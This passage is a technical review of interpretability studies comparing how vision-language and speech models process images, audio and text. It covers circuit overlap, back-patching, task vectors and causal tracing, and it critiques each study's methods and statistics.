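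The query positions also contain different kinds of text. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, showed two VLMs short videos, each with two Italian descriptions, one correct and one with a small error. For example, a girl might walk on a carpet in one description and on a path in the other. The researchers blocked attention to the video from different parts of the prompt and measured how often the models still gave the correct description a higher probability.

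On spatial and causal questions, blocking the instruction to choose a description changed accuracy by less than 1 point. Blocking the instruction and both descriptions lowered accuracy by 10.6 to 15.5 points, which removed roughly 80% to 90% of the models' gain from the video. Blocking only the response had little effect. Nouns in the descriptions were among the words that depended most on access to the video.

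Visual information therefore passes mainly through the text of the possible answers, which the three-part split would count as query positions, along with the instruction. This fits the finding that listing possible answers moves recognition to the route through the question. But Testa and colleagues used ablation, so the small effect of blocking the response doesn't rule out that the models normally read some information directly from the video.

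The pattern was less clear for questions about the order of events. Even without blocking, the models preferred the correct description only 43% to 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. Part of the problem was language, since accuracy was at most 25% when the correct description contained "while", with or without the video.

The division between data and query also depends on which comes first. A token can usually attend only to earlier tokens, so when the data comes before the question, as in the five paired tasks, the model can't use the question while processing the data tokens. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question before the image in prompts to Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

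A simple classifier could then predict from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object. The classifier did no better than chance when the prompt asked no such question. The researchers also extracted a steering direction for relevance and added it to the tokens of irrelevant objects. For example, this could make the model include a blue cross when asked to count green shapes. The steering worked in about 60% of the counting cases and nearly all cases in the other two tasks, and random directions of the same length worked less well.

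When the question comes before the image, the model does part of the selection of the relevant object at the data positions. Its processing of text data would presumably change similarly if the text came after the question, and the data parts of the two circuits might then have more in common. Nikankin and colleagues did not test this order.

### Why the data parts differ

The data parts aren't interchangeable, probably because words and images enter the decoder at different stages of processing. The decoder has to build the meaning of a word from its token and context, while the image encoder has already done much of the equivalent work for a picture.

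Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, studied PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model with 18 decoder layers. The image tokens' states changed little from one layer to the next, especially in the first ten layers. Copying these states from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 hardly changed the model's output, while doing the same with text tokens changed it drastically.

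This comparison exaggerates the contrast. The text tokens included the final token, where the model produces its answer, so overwriting them with early states was bound to ruin the output. Late changes to image tokens might also have no effect only because the model has already extracted the relevant information from them.

Other models seem to do more with image tokens inside the decoder. According to *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026), blocking attention from text to image in layers 6 to 12 of LLaVA-OneVision did no harm, but removing the image tokens from those layers did a lot of harm. So the model must process the image in those layers before passing information to the text. In the original LLaVA, both steps happen at the same time.

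### Features for images and for text

Heads and neurons can't show whether a model represents "three" the same way when the input is the digit as when it is a picture of three cups. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Gemma-3-4B instead. They trained a sparse network on text and images to imitate the MLP in each of the model's 34 decoder layers, and drew attribution graphs for prompts that contained a picture.

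Features that combined a visual concept with its meaning in language appeared mainly from about layer 20. For an image of Mars, earlier features responded to how planets look, and later ones responded to both the planet's appearance and the word "Mars". When the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those for Earth, later features and the output changed to Earth. This late convergence is consistent with the near-zero overlap at the data positions and the greater overlap at the last token.

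Arithmetic fits the three-part split less well. Given a picture of "1 + 2", the model had visual features for the numeral 3 in its middle layers, although the picture contained no 3. If the model uses visual features to do part of the sum, its image-specific processing includes some calculation as well as reading the digits. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result. In later layers, they also found features for mathematical operations that seemed to work with meaning rather than appearance.

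In another example, the model answered "five" for an image of a hand with six fingers. In the graph, features for the appearance of a hand led to the number five, and there was no feature for six objects, so the model seems to have used the usual number of fingers instead of counting. A list with "finger" written six times would not activate these visual features, so the text and image versions of a counting question can involve different procedures.

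Image and text representations mix at different depths in different models. *Through the LENS* (2026) divides the internal states of two VLMs into local regions and counts those that contain both image and text tokens. In LLaVA, these regions rose from none at layer 8 to 5.7% of all regions at layer 29. In the other model, they fell from 5.7% at layer 9 to 0.7% at layer 18, then rose to 1.5% at layer 27. Other models may therefore not share Gemma's pattern of late convergence.

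Counting shared features can also underestimate how much a model shares between images and text. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) reports that a model can represent one concept along different directions for the two modalities. A sparse network may then assign the concept two features, and a researcher would count neither as shared even if both have the same effect on later layers. Activating one feature in place of the other, as in the Mars experiment, is a better test than counting.

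Yang and colleagues studied one model, grouped the features into circuits by hand and judged the interventions mostly by inspecting the output. They did not trace the same question in text form. Graphs for a written and a pictured "1 + 2" would show whether the visual features for 3 lead to the same later features as the written sum does. Swapping those features between the two prompts would test whether the model can finish the calculation with either set.

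## Moving processing between text and images by patching

Swapping circuit parts suggested that VLMs do worse with images mainly because of what happens at the data positions. Nikankin and colleagues then examined the internal states there and found that image tokens come to resemble the matching text only in later layers, after the question's tokens have already received much of their information from the image. If this delay causes errors, a model should do better when its late image states are available earlier. They tested this by copying those states back into earlier layers.

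### Late resemblance to text

To measure resemblance, the researchers ran the image version and the text version of a prompt and compared the residual streams at the data positions, one layer at a time. For each image token, they took the highest cosine similarity to any token of the matching text, then averaged over the n image tokens:

similarity = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the state of image token i and tⱼ is the state of text token j at the same layer. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The score increased with depth, but the rate varied between models. In Gemma, the score was high through most of the network.

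Comparing only states from the same layer can miss image tokens' resemblance to text in earlier layers. *LatentLens* (2026) compares image tokens with text states from every layer. In a model built on OLMo-7B, image tokens entering the decoder were mostly closest to text states from layer 8, and they matched text from their own layer only from about layer 8 onwards. In a model built on Qwen2-7B, image tokens from all layers were closest to text from layer 16.

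Image tokens are unlike raw word vectors when they enter the decoder. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) found that the cosine similarity between the two had an average magnitude of only 0.06 to 0.08 in three LLaVA models. But the image tokens already carry meaning. In PaliGemma, Shanbhag and colleagues found that an image patch's nearest neighbours at the decoder's input were visually related patches, while a word's were mostly variants of the same word.

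If image tokens start at a later stage of processing than words, part of the rise in similarity could come from the text reaching that stage in later layers. This complicates the reasoning behind the experiment, because an image state from a late layer may resemble text from late layers without resembling text at the earlier layer it is copied into.

### Copying late states into early layers

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique, called back-patching, to study two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to work out that the performer is John Lennon, and then recall that his wife was Yoko Ono. The paper examined questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately.

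In the six language models they tested, the researchers could often read "John Lennon" from the state at the word "Imagine" in the early layers, while the final answer appeared at the last token only in later layers. If the first step finishes late, the second must happen in layers that may not contain the necessary fact. The researchers therefore copied a token's state from a later layer into an earlier one, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. For up to 66% of the questions the models had answered wrongly, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. Users could not expect that much improvement in practice, because picking the right layers for each question requires knowing the answer.

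Nikankin and colleagues applied back-patching to all the image tokens at once. They first ran the model normally on the image and question, and stored the image tokens' states from a window of one, three or five consecutive layers. They then ran the model again on the same prompt, replacing the image tokens' states in an equally wide window of earlier layers with the stored states. The model computed everything else as usual.

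For example, the best setting for factual recall in Pixtral patched image states from layers 30 to 34 into layers 16 to 20. From then on, the question's tokens could attend to image states that had already been through more than 30 layers.

Both runs use the same prompt, so the patch can't bring in an answer from another prompt. The image comes before the question, so the stored states don't depend on the question. If the question came first, as in the experiments by Song and colleagues, the late states would already reflect it, and back-patching might have a different effect.

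The researchers searched for the best source and destination layers for each model and task. They say they took sources from the second half of the network and destinations from the first half. In a model with 40 layers, this gives 19 × 21 = 399 pairs, each with three possible window sizes. Some of the best pairs they list are outside that range, so the actual search must have been wider. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B-VL, for example, they list source layer 11 and destination layer 7, which are both in the first half of the model's 28 layers.

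### How much accuracy the model gains

Back-patching raised accuracy on image prompts by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between image and text prompts. The table shows the gains for three of the five tasks in percentage points, with the original gap in brackets.

| Model | Colour ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-VL | +0.6 (12.6) | +0.3 (5.4) | +2.1 (4.8) |
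| Pixtral-12B | +4.0 (no gap) | +2.4 (38.4) | +17.8 (28.6) |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.5 (30.1) | +1.8 (14.2) | +5.5 (6.1) |

The overall average implies a mean gain of about 5.5 points for counting and arithmetic. Few of the individual results are close to "a third of the gap". Back-patching closed 44% to 90% of the gap for sentiment, but 6% to 13% for factual recall and about 5% for colour ordering in the two models that had a gap there. Pixtral's sentiment result accounts for about a quarter of all the points gained, and without it the average gain would be 3.7 points.

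The choice of layers probably inflates these figures. Nikankin and colleagues report the best setting for each model and task, and they don't mention using a separate set of prompts to choose it. Suppose a patch changes the model's answer on 20 of the 245 sentiment images, and each change is as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one. Accuracy would then typically move up or down by about 1.8 points. The best of several hundred such patches could easily appear to gain 4 points, even if none of them helped.

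The pattern in the table fits this concern. Gains range from 0.3 to 2.4 points in the five results from tasks with more than 1,000 images, and from 2.1 to 17.8 points in the four from tasks with fewer than 500. The tasks also differ in other ways, and a gain of 17.8 points is far too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller gains might disappear on new images.

Back-patching also raised accuracy in a larger test of 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about images. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.2% in Qwen, from 62.2% to 66.2% in Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% in Gemma. The researchers again seem to have chosen the layers using the same questions they tested on, but random changes largely cancel out over 3,000 questions, so this choice is unlikely to explain all of the 3-to-5-point gains.

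### Extra computation

Back-patching also adds computation, because the image tokens pass through some layers twice. Gemma's best setting for counting moves states from layer 36 to layer 5, so the tokens repeat about 30 layers. The gain might come from this extra computation and have little to do with resemblance to text.

As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied back-patching to the data tokens of the text prompts. Because these tokens are already text, any improvement would have to come from the extra computation. The gain was smaller for text than for images in about 79% of cases. The main exception was factual recall in Qwen and Gemma, where text gained more than images for over half of the layer pairs.

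This control favours the researchers' explanation more than it should, because the text prompts often had little room to improve. In Gemma, back-patching could raise sentiment accuracy by at most 1.3 points on text prompts and 7.4 points on image prompts. Qwen and Gemma had just as little room to improve on text arithmetic. The control would be fairer if the researchers measured what share of the wrong answers each patch corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

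The 79% also measures only how often images came out ahead, not by how much. Many layer pairs may lower accuracy in both versions, and such a pair would still count in favour of images if it lowered accuracy less for images than for text. That could happen often if text states are more sensitive to being moved between layers, as the patching in PaliGemma suggested.

The researchers also repeated the patch up to ten times, adding computation each time. Accuracy fell after the first application in all but one combination of model and task. They attribute the decline to states drifting increasingly far from those that occurred in training. More processing is not always better, then, but the added computation could still be why the first extra pass helps.

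The results for Gemma give some indirect support to the resemblance explanation. Its image tokens are unlike text only in the earliest layers, and its biggest gains, in counting, arithmetic and sentiment, came from patching into layers 3 to 5. For colour ordering and factual recall, the best destinations were layers 24 and 20, and the gains were small. A direct test would measure how much each patch increases the similarity to text at the destination layer and check whether that predicts the gain in accuracy. The two explanations may also describe the same process, since the model may need the additional layers to turn image states into something it can use like text.

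### Facts about pictured people and landmarks

Factual recall from a photograph takes two steps, like the question about "Imagine", because the model has to recognise the subject before it can recall the fact. Back-patching was designed for this kind of problem, so its small benefit here is surprising.

One reason may be that many of the errors come from failing to recognise what the image shows. Moving the image states to an earlier layer can't help if they never contain the identity. Venhoff and colleagues kept only the images that each VLM could identify, then compared its answers about them with those of the text model it was built from, which was given the names. On 1,000 questions, Pixtral-12B scored 36% from images and its text model 41% from names. Gemma-3-12B, which was trained on images from the start and so served as its own comparison, scored 40% on both. In the five-task study,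 which did not remove unrecognised images in this way, the gaps were 38.4 points for Pixtral and 14.2 for Gemma. The questions differ, but the contrast suggests that these two models often fail to recognise the person or landmark.

A gap often remains even when the model recognises the image. Venhoff and colleagues found one in 11 of the 14 models they tested, and it was largest in the LLaVA family. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of filter to images of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 27.6% of the questions correctly from images and 45.3% from names, while Qwen2-VL answered 43.3% from images and 47.6% from names. When asked for the spouse or parent of a pictured person, models commonly named the pictured person instead, as if they had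 stopped after identifying them.

*VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares models' accuracy on questions given as text with their accuracy on the same questions shown as images. The loss with images ranged from 0.3 points in one model to 31.0 in another, and recent stronger models tended to lose little. Where a gap remained, its size could depend heavily on the kind of question. Ovis2.5-9B lost 1.0 point on perception questions, 9.4 on reasoning and 15.7 on knowledge.

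Venhoff and colleagues argue that LLaVA models recognise the subject of an image too late. In text models, early MLPs add facts about the subject to its representation. If a VLM identifies the subject of an image only in its middle layers, the representation has already passed these MLPs.

To check this, they added noise to the tokens of the name or the image and used attribution patching to score each attention and MLP block. All the text models relied on early blocks at the name and on middle-to-late blocks at the last token. When the subject was pictured, the three LLaVA models relied only on the middle-to-late blocks at the last token. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both groups of blocks for pictures and names, so these two models seem to use the same recall circuit for both, at least at the coarse level of whole blocks.

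The researchers then tried to supply the missing step. They selected 100 questions for each LLaVA model that it got wrong and its text model got right. They stored the text model's early MLP outputs at the subject's name and inserted them into the early layers of the LLaVA model. An image has no matching name tokens, so they used gradients to find the position where the insertion would do most to favour the text model's answer. This is the share of the questions that the models then answered correctly:

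| Intervention | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| Text model's MLP outputs, chosen position | 35% |
| Text model's MLP outputs, random position | 16% |
| Back-patching of the image tokens | 13% |

The 35% shows that later layers in the LLaVA models can use facts supplied by early MLPs. It is weaker evidence about why the models failed, because the inserted outputs may contain the answer. The text model has the subject's name, and its MLPs may already have added "Argentina" for a question about where a glacier is. The method also used the text model's answer, which was right for all 100 questions, to choose the position, so it could not be applied to a question with an unknown answer.

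Back-patching tests the timing more directly, since it only moves the model's own image states to an earlier layer. It corrected just 13% of the errors, although the researchers used one fixed set of layers for each model instead of searching hundreds of pairs. In the two smaller models, the states moved by only five layers. Some of the corrections may also be luck, because any disturbance can change an answer, and a change can't lower the score on questions the model already gets wrong.

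### Late recognition or late reading

The identity of a pictured person could reach the question's tokens late either because the image tokens don't contain it until the middle layers, or because they contain it earlier but the model doesn't yet move it to the other tokens.

Venhoff and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the pictured object from the model's states at the question's tokens. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones, while in Gemma and Qwen it was high in all layers. But these classifiers only show at which layer the object's identity reaches the question's tokens, so the results fit both explanations.

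Two patching experiments by Cohen and colleagues help separate them. In the first, they asked a model to name the person or thing in one image and replaced the image tokens' states at one layer with those from another image. If the model named the second subject, it had not yet finished taking information from the image tokens at that layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, swaps up to layer 14 changed the answer every time, and the answer abruptly reverted to the original subject when the swap was made at layer 20. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE with different image encoders, this change came at around layers 17 and 24.

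In the second experiment, they froze the image tokens by copying their states from an early layer into every later layer up to about layer 20, so that the decoder could read the image but not process it further. With the states frozen from the start, one version of LLaVA-MORE still named almost 50% of the subjects it normally recognised, and the other more than 30%. For these subjects, the image encoder had supplied enough information for the decoder to identify them without processing the image tokens further. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more layers of processing to reach the same level.

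Cohen and colleagues found that the gap in recall was slightly larger for subjects that the model can identify from early image states. It should be smaller for these subjects if late recognition caused it. In the version of LLaVA-MORE with the CLIP image encoder, accuracy was 18.2 points lower with images than with names for subjects identified early, and 15.4 points lower for the rest. They suggest that the identity is present early but that attention doesn't carry it to the question in time.

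However, the model also answered more questions correctly from names for the subjects it identified early (44.2%, compared with 34.7% for the others), so its accuracy had further to fall. With images, it kept 59% of its accuracy with names for subjects identified early and 55% for the others. In the version with the SigLIP encoder, the shares were 56% and 50%. On this measure, early identification seems to help only a little, and most of the loss remains. Late reading is therefore at least part of the problem in these models. This would also explain why back-patching the image tokens does so little for facts, since an earlier copy of the identity doesn't help if the question's tokens don't attend to it until the middle layers.

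Shanbhag and colleagues replaced a few image tokens at the input of PaliGemma's decoder with the word vectors most similar to them, which increased attention to those positions. They attribute this to the token's form rather than its meaning. But the closest word vector may mean something quite different from the image patch, and they didn't measure whether the model answered better.

A model can also avoid the problem by writing the name down. Venhoff and colleagues asked models to describe the image, identify the subject and only then answer. The name then enters the model as text, and the early MLPs can process it normally. These are the percentages of correct answers:

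| Model | Name | Image | Name, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

Reasoning helped most models more with images than with names, as expected if the missing name was the problem. But with reasoning, three of the five models did better with an image than with a name, so reasoning must do more than restore the name. An image can contain other clues, such as a national team shirt that indicates an athlete's language.

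### Inserting a task learned from text

The experiments so far move information about the content of an image. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2025) instead moves information about the task to perform on it. From pairs such as "Greece : Athens" and "Peru : Lima", a model can infer that it should give the capital. Earlier research had found that language models summarise such a task in the residual stream at a single token, and this summary is called a task vector. The paper tests whether a task vector made from written examples would work on an image.

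The six tasks were to name a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, and a food's colour or flavour. In the first run, the model read five written examples, and the researchers stored the output of one layer at the token just before an answer. In the second run, the model received only an image, and the researchers replaced the state at the corresponding token and layer with the stored vector. They chose the layer for each model using separate validation examples, which avoids the selection problem in back-patching, and then tested that layer on 100 new examples per task.

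The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks, in percent. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 14%.

| Information about the task | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Written examples in the prompt | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18 | 43 |
| Vector from image examples | – | 20 | 31 |
| Vector from written examples | 32 | 31 | 51 |

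(LLaVA-1.5 can't learn from several image examples in one prompt.)

The vector can't contain the answer, because the model computes it from examples about other countries, animals or foods, so the model must still identify the new picture and recall the fact. This makes the result easier to interpret than that of inserting MLP outputs in LLaVA. It also goes further than the interchange test, because while the model processes an image, its later layers use a signal computed from text.

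The patch overwrites whatever that token had gathered from the image up to that layer, so the model has to move the identity of the pictured thing to the token in later layers. Fierro and colleagues found the same order in recall across languages, where the relation reaches the last token earlier than the subject does.

One vector works better than the full examples it came from. When the prompt contained written examples followed by an image, the models tended to ignore the examples and name what they saw, answering "Capybara", for example, when the task was to give the Latin name. Patching forces the task on the model at the point where it produces its answer. The comparison therefore shows a failure to apply the task to an image, but is weak evidence about how much information the vector holds.

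The vector from written examples also outperformed the one from image examples, by 20 points in Idefics2. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples produce a noisier vector because the model has to recognise each picture before it can work out the task. When they plotted the text and image vectors in two dimensions, the vectors clustered by task, not modality, but the states of the image and text tokens did not cluster by task.

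The results vary by task. In LLaVA, the vector did no better than always giving the most common answer when the task was to name an animal's young (18%) or a food's flavour (31%). For capitals, Idefics2 scored 61% with the vector from text but 71% with image examples in the prompt. All six tasks are simple associations with short answers, and the researchers scored only the first token. The experiment can't show whether a vector could carry a task with several steps, such as counting the objects of one colour.

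### What training on images changes

LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 began as text-only models, so Luo and colleagues could compare task vectors from before and after training on images. The vectors for the same written examples were very similar, with a cosine of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with 0.58 between mismatched vectors. Inserting the text-only model's vector into the VLM gave 37% accuracy on images in LLaVA and 52% in Idefics2, slightly better than the VLM's own vectors. Training on images therefore seems to have connected images to an existing task representation without replacing it.

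Training on images can also change how a model handles text. In a 2026 experiment with a synthetic retrieval task, a transformer trained only on text answered perfectly on inputs like its training data but failed to generalise to unfamiliar ones. Further training on a version of the task with image tokens nearly doubled its accuracy on the unfamiliar text inputs. Some VLMs also find information in long texts better than the language models they were built from.

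This kind of transfer differs from patching because training can alter the components that process both modalities, whereas patching tests whether a trained model can already use a state from the other modality. To attribute the effect to the images and not just to the longer training, one would also have to compare the model with one trained on text for the same additional time.

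## Text and speech versions of one task

A recording of a sentence contains the same words as the written version, whereas a photograph of a landmark doesn't contain the landmark's name. If a model uses different circuits for the recording and the text, the difference must come from the form of the input, not its content. The match isn't perfect, because a voice also conveys tone and identity, and a model may misrecognize a word. The studies below mostly used synthetic voices and questions that depend only on the words.

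### When a recording and a transcript disagree

Cho and colleagues studied Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font" and the same sentence with "Open". Other pairs differed in a negation, a number or a length of time. Each model received one sentence as audio and the other as text, and answered a written question about the detail with "A" or "B". Neither answer is right, so a model that weighted both sources equally would choose the recording's answer half the time.

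Both models tended to follow the text. Ultravox followed it in 56% to 66% of cases, whichever source came first. Qwen2-Audio followed it in about 70% of cases when the text came second, but only 47% to 50% when the recording came second.

To see how each model processes the two sources, the researchers searched for a text circuit and an audio circuit separately, with the two sentences of a pair as the minimal pair. At equal size, the audio circuits were generally less faithful, so the models seem to spread the processing of speech over more components. This is the normalised overlap between the two circuits, next to the figures for text and images from Nikankin and colleagues:

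| Positions | Text and audio | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Data | about 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio, above 0.40 in Ultravox | close to 0 |
| Query | 0.54 to 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Generation | 0.66 to 0.89 | 0.38 |

The high overlap at the query and generation positions may be partly due to the answer format. In every task, the model had to match a word to one of two lettered options and output the letter, and this step is the same for speech and text. The image study mostly used open answers. Measuring the overlap between the text circuits for two different tasks, such as the number and negation tasks, would show how much of the 0.66 to 0.89 overlap comes from choosing a letter.

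The interchange test gave the same pattern as for images. Swapping the query or generation parts of the two circuits preserved most of the faithfulness, while swapping the data parts reduced it to nearly the level of random components. This result is surprising for Ultravox, because its two data parts share many components. The shared components must not be enough on their own, and the rest seem to perform functions that the other circuit's components can't.

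### Why the two models differ at the data positions

The most likely explanation is how developers trained the models. Das (2026) notes in *Inherited Heads* that Ultravox was trained to handle speech while the weights of its Llama model stayed fixed. Training on text therefore determined what every attention head and neuron in its decoder does, and the parts that convert speech had to produce vectors those components could already use. Qwen2-Audio's developers trained its language model together with the audio encoder, so the language model could develop separate components for audio.

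*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, however, reports that text is much easier to decode from the speech vectors that enter the decoder in Qwen2-Audio than in Ultravox. This doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen2-Audio treats speech more like text, because a classifier trained to decode text can find words in a form that the model's text components don't use. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, found that speech and text states in Qwen2-Audio had little similarity through the middle layers and became similar only in the last ones.

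The models' answers fit the training explanation too. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* compares each model with a pipeline that transcribes the speech first and then gives the transcript to the same kind of language model. When Ultravox and its pipeline both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. On tasks that depend only on the words, Ultravox's agreement with its pipeline was 0.75 to 0.93 and Qwen2-Audio's was 0.54 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers.

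The same paper argues that both models depend on an internal text representation, because erasing the directions that predict the spoken words reduced their accuracy to almost 0% on every task. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the erasure also applied while the models were writing their answers and may have destroyed their ability to produce text rather than their understanding of speech. Guessing would score 50% on the sentiment task, so the models must have stopped giving usable answers.

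The training explanation remains a guess, because there are only two models and they differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train one language model on speech twice, once with its weights fixed and once with them free to change, and compare the circuits.

### What the ablations show about suppression

Cho and colleagues next removed circuits on inputs where the recording and the text disagreed. They replaced the activations of either the text circuit at the text tokens or the audio circuit at the audio tokens with their averages. The table shows the percentage of answers that then followed the recording, averaged over the four tasks.

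| Model | Intact | Text circuit removed | Audio circuit removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 39 | 78 | 22 | 49 |
| Ultravox | 28 | 90 | 3 | 40 |

Once the text circuit was removed, the recording determined most answers, so the information from the recording must still be intact when the model follows the text. Removing the audio circuit made the models follow the text even more, except in Qwen2-Audio's negation task, where the share of answers following the recording rose from 40% to 45%. With both circuits removed, Ultravox still followed the text more often than the recording, so components outside the two circuits must contribute to the bias.

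The researchers conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. The ablations don't establish this, because they would give the same result if the text and audio simply competed. Suppose the text adds 3 to the logit of "A" and the recording adds 2 to the logit of "B". The model answers "A". Removing the text's contribution changes the answer to "B", even though nothing had weakened the recording's contribution. By the same reasoning, one could also say that the audio circuit suppresses the text.

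One could tell suppression from competition by measuring how much the logits change when the recording switches from "closed" to "open", first with the text circuit working and then with it disabled. If the text suppresses the audio, the switch should change the logits less while the text circuit is working. If the text and audio only compete, the change should be about the same in both cases.

### Strengthening the audio by back-patching

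Cho and colleagues also tried back-patching, copying the audio tokens' states from a late layer into an early one. Across both models and eight languages, the share of answers that followed the recording rose from 0.35 to 0.46, where 0.50 is balanced. Qwen2-Audio gained 16 percentage points and Ultravox 7. They chose the layers on 50 examples for each task and language and measured the effect on 100 others, so these gains don't have the selection problem of the image experiment.

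The size of the gain depends on the setting. In English it was 10 points for Qwen2-Audio and 3 for Ultravox. With recordings of human voices, it averaged 13 points for Qwen2-Audio and 2 for Ultravox. When the researchers used one fixed pair of layers for Qwen2-Audio throughout, the average gain fell to 6 points, and in English the model followed the recording slightly less than before.

When the recording and the text agreed, back-patching left Qwen2-Audio's accuracy at about 92%, so it did not move the share towards 0.50 merely by making the model answer at random. It also moved two other models past an even split between recording and text. Qwen3-Omni-30B went from following the recording in 48% of cases to 64% in English, and SALMONN went from 50% to 58% across the eight languages. So the patch makes models rely more on audio, even if they already relied on it about as much as on text.

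One explanation is that late audio states resemble text, as with images. In Qwen2-Audio, the last layer was the best source in 23 of the 32 combinations of language and task, which fits the finding that the model's speech and text states become similar only near the end. But the patch also made the audio vectors about 46% longer and increased the last token's attention to them. The audio might therefore have gained influence because its signal was stronger rather than because it was more like text. Lengthening the early audio vectors by the same factor, without changing their direction, would be a useful control.

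### Attention heads chosen from written text

Another experiment tested whether components identified from text alone can perform a task in speech. Das played models a recording of six people speaking in turn and asked what one of them talked about. The models described the right speaker in only 6% to 16% of trials, no better than guessing.

Das then gave text-only models a written version of the task, with six labelled passages, and ranked their attention heads by how much their attention shifted to the passage in question. The text model was the one inside the speech model for Ultravox and SALMONN, and a related model with the same layout for Qwen2-Audio. The text and speech models shared 66 of their top 100 heads for Qwen2-Audio, 71 for Ultravox and 74 for SALMONN, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

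Next, Das used the 100 heads from the text model to steer the speech model, adding a constant to their attention scores to force them to attend to one speaker's part of the recording and not the others. Qwen2-Audio then described that speaker in 95% of trials, Ultravox in 85% and SALMONN in 81%. When Das made the same change to 100 random heads from similar layers, the rates were 13%, 45% and 15%.

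These heads can clearly carry information about a chosen speaker to the answer, although nobody used audio to select them. The experiment doesn't show that they can find the speaker, because the researcher directs them to the speaker. It is also unclear whether the overlap with the text model matters. In each speech model, Das compared the shared heads with an equal number chosen at random from that model's own top 100, and the random heads steered almost as well or better.

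The overlap in Qwen2-Audio is nearly as high as in Ultravox, even though its text and audio circuits share almost nothing at the data positions. The two results are compatible because Das ranked heads by their attention from the last token, where the text and audio circuits overlap heavily in both models.

### Recalling a fact from speech

*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) examines SpiritLM, a model that treats speech much more like text. SpiritLM converts speech into tokens from a fixed set. Its developers built it on Llama 2 and trained it on sequences that mix these tokens with written words. The researchers took unfinished factual sentences, such as "The capital of Italy is", turned them into synthetic speech, and kept those that the model completed correctly. The results cover 754 prompts.

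They used causal tracing, as Fierro and colleagues had done across languages. They added noise to the tokens of the subject ("Italy"), then restored internal states one at a time and scored each state by how much restoring it raised the probability of the right answer.

With written prompts, SpiritLM gave nearly the same results as the Llama model it came from. Restoring states had a strong effect at the subject in the earlier layers, especially in the MLPs, and at the last token in the upper layers. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more diffuse, though some remained around the subject. Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism carries over only partly from text to speech, but they caution that noise in the experiment or an imperfect mapping between speech tokens and words could also explain the difference. A speech recogniser got 19% of the words in the synthetic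 prompts wrong, although names are hard to transcribe.

The difference in the number of tokens could produce the same result. A written name may be two or three tokens, while a spoken one is spread over many. Restoring one speech token then returns little of the missing information, even if the model recalls the fact in the same way for speech as for text. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) illustrates how thinly models spread their processing over speech. In one Qwen model, each token of a written passage drew 7.5 times as much attention as each token of the same passage read aloud, and in another it drew 9.2 times as much.

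The measure may add to the problem. If the model assigns the right answer less probability when the question is spoken, there is less probability to restore, so every effect will be smaller. Restoring all the subject tokens together and expressing the result as a share of the lost probability would make the two versions comparable. Until someone does this, the weak effect for speech is poor evidence that the mechanism differs.

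### Whether similar representations lead to equal performance

Speech models usually answer spoken questions less accurately than written ones. Many researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the models' internal states for speech and for text. Two studies reach different conclusions about how much removing the mismatch would help.

In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained four language models to accept speech, each in two ways: by adjusting all the weights, and by using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. After training, the models scored about 16 points lower on spoken questions than on written ones. The researchers saved each model at several stages of training and compared this gap with the average cosine similarity between the model's internal states for speech and for text. Greater similarity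 went with a smaller gap, and explained 75% of the variation in the gap among the LoRA models and 39% among the fully trained models.

Similarity and performance on speech both tend to improve during training, so this correlation could arise without any causal link. Xiang and colleagues therefore tested the link by changing the speech vectors. For each word of a question, they found the speech vector most similar to the word's text vector and either rotated it to the text vector's direction or rescaled it to the text vector's length. They did this for all the words or only for the three worst matches. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

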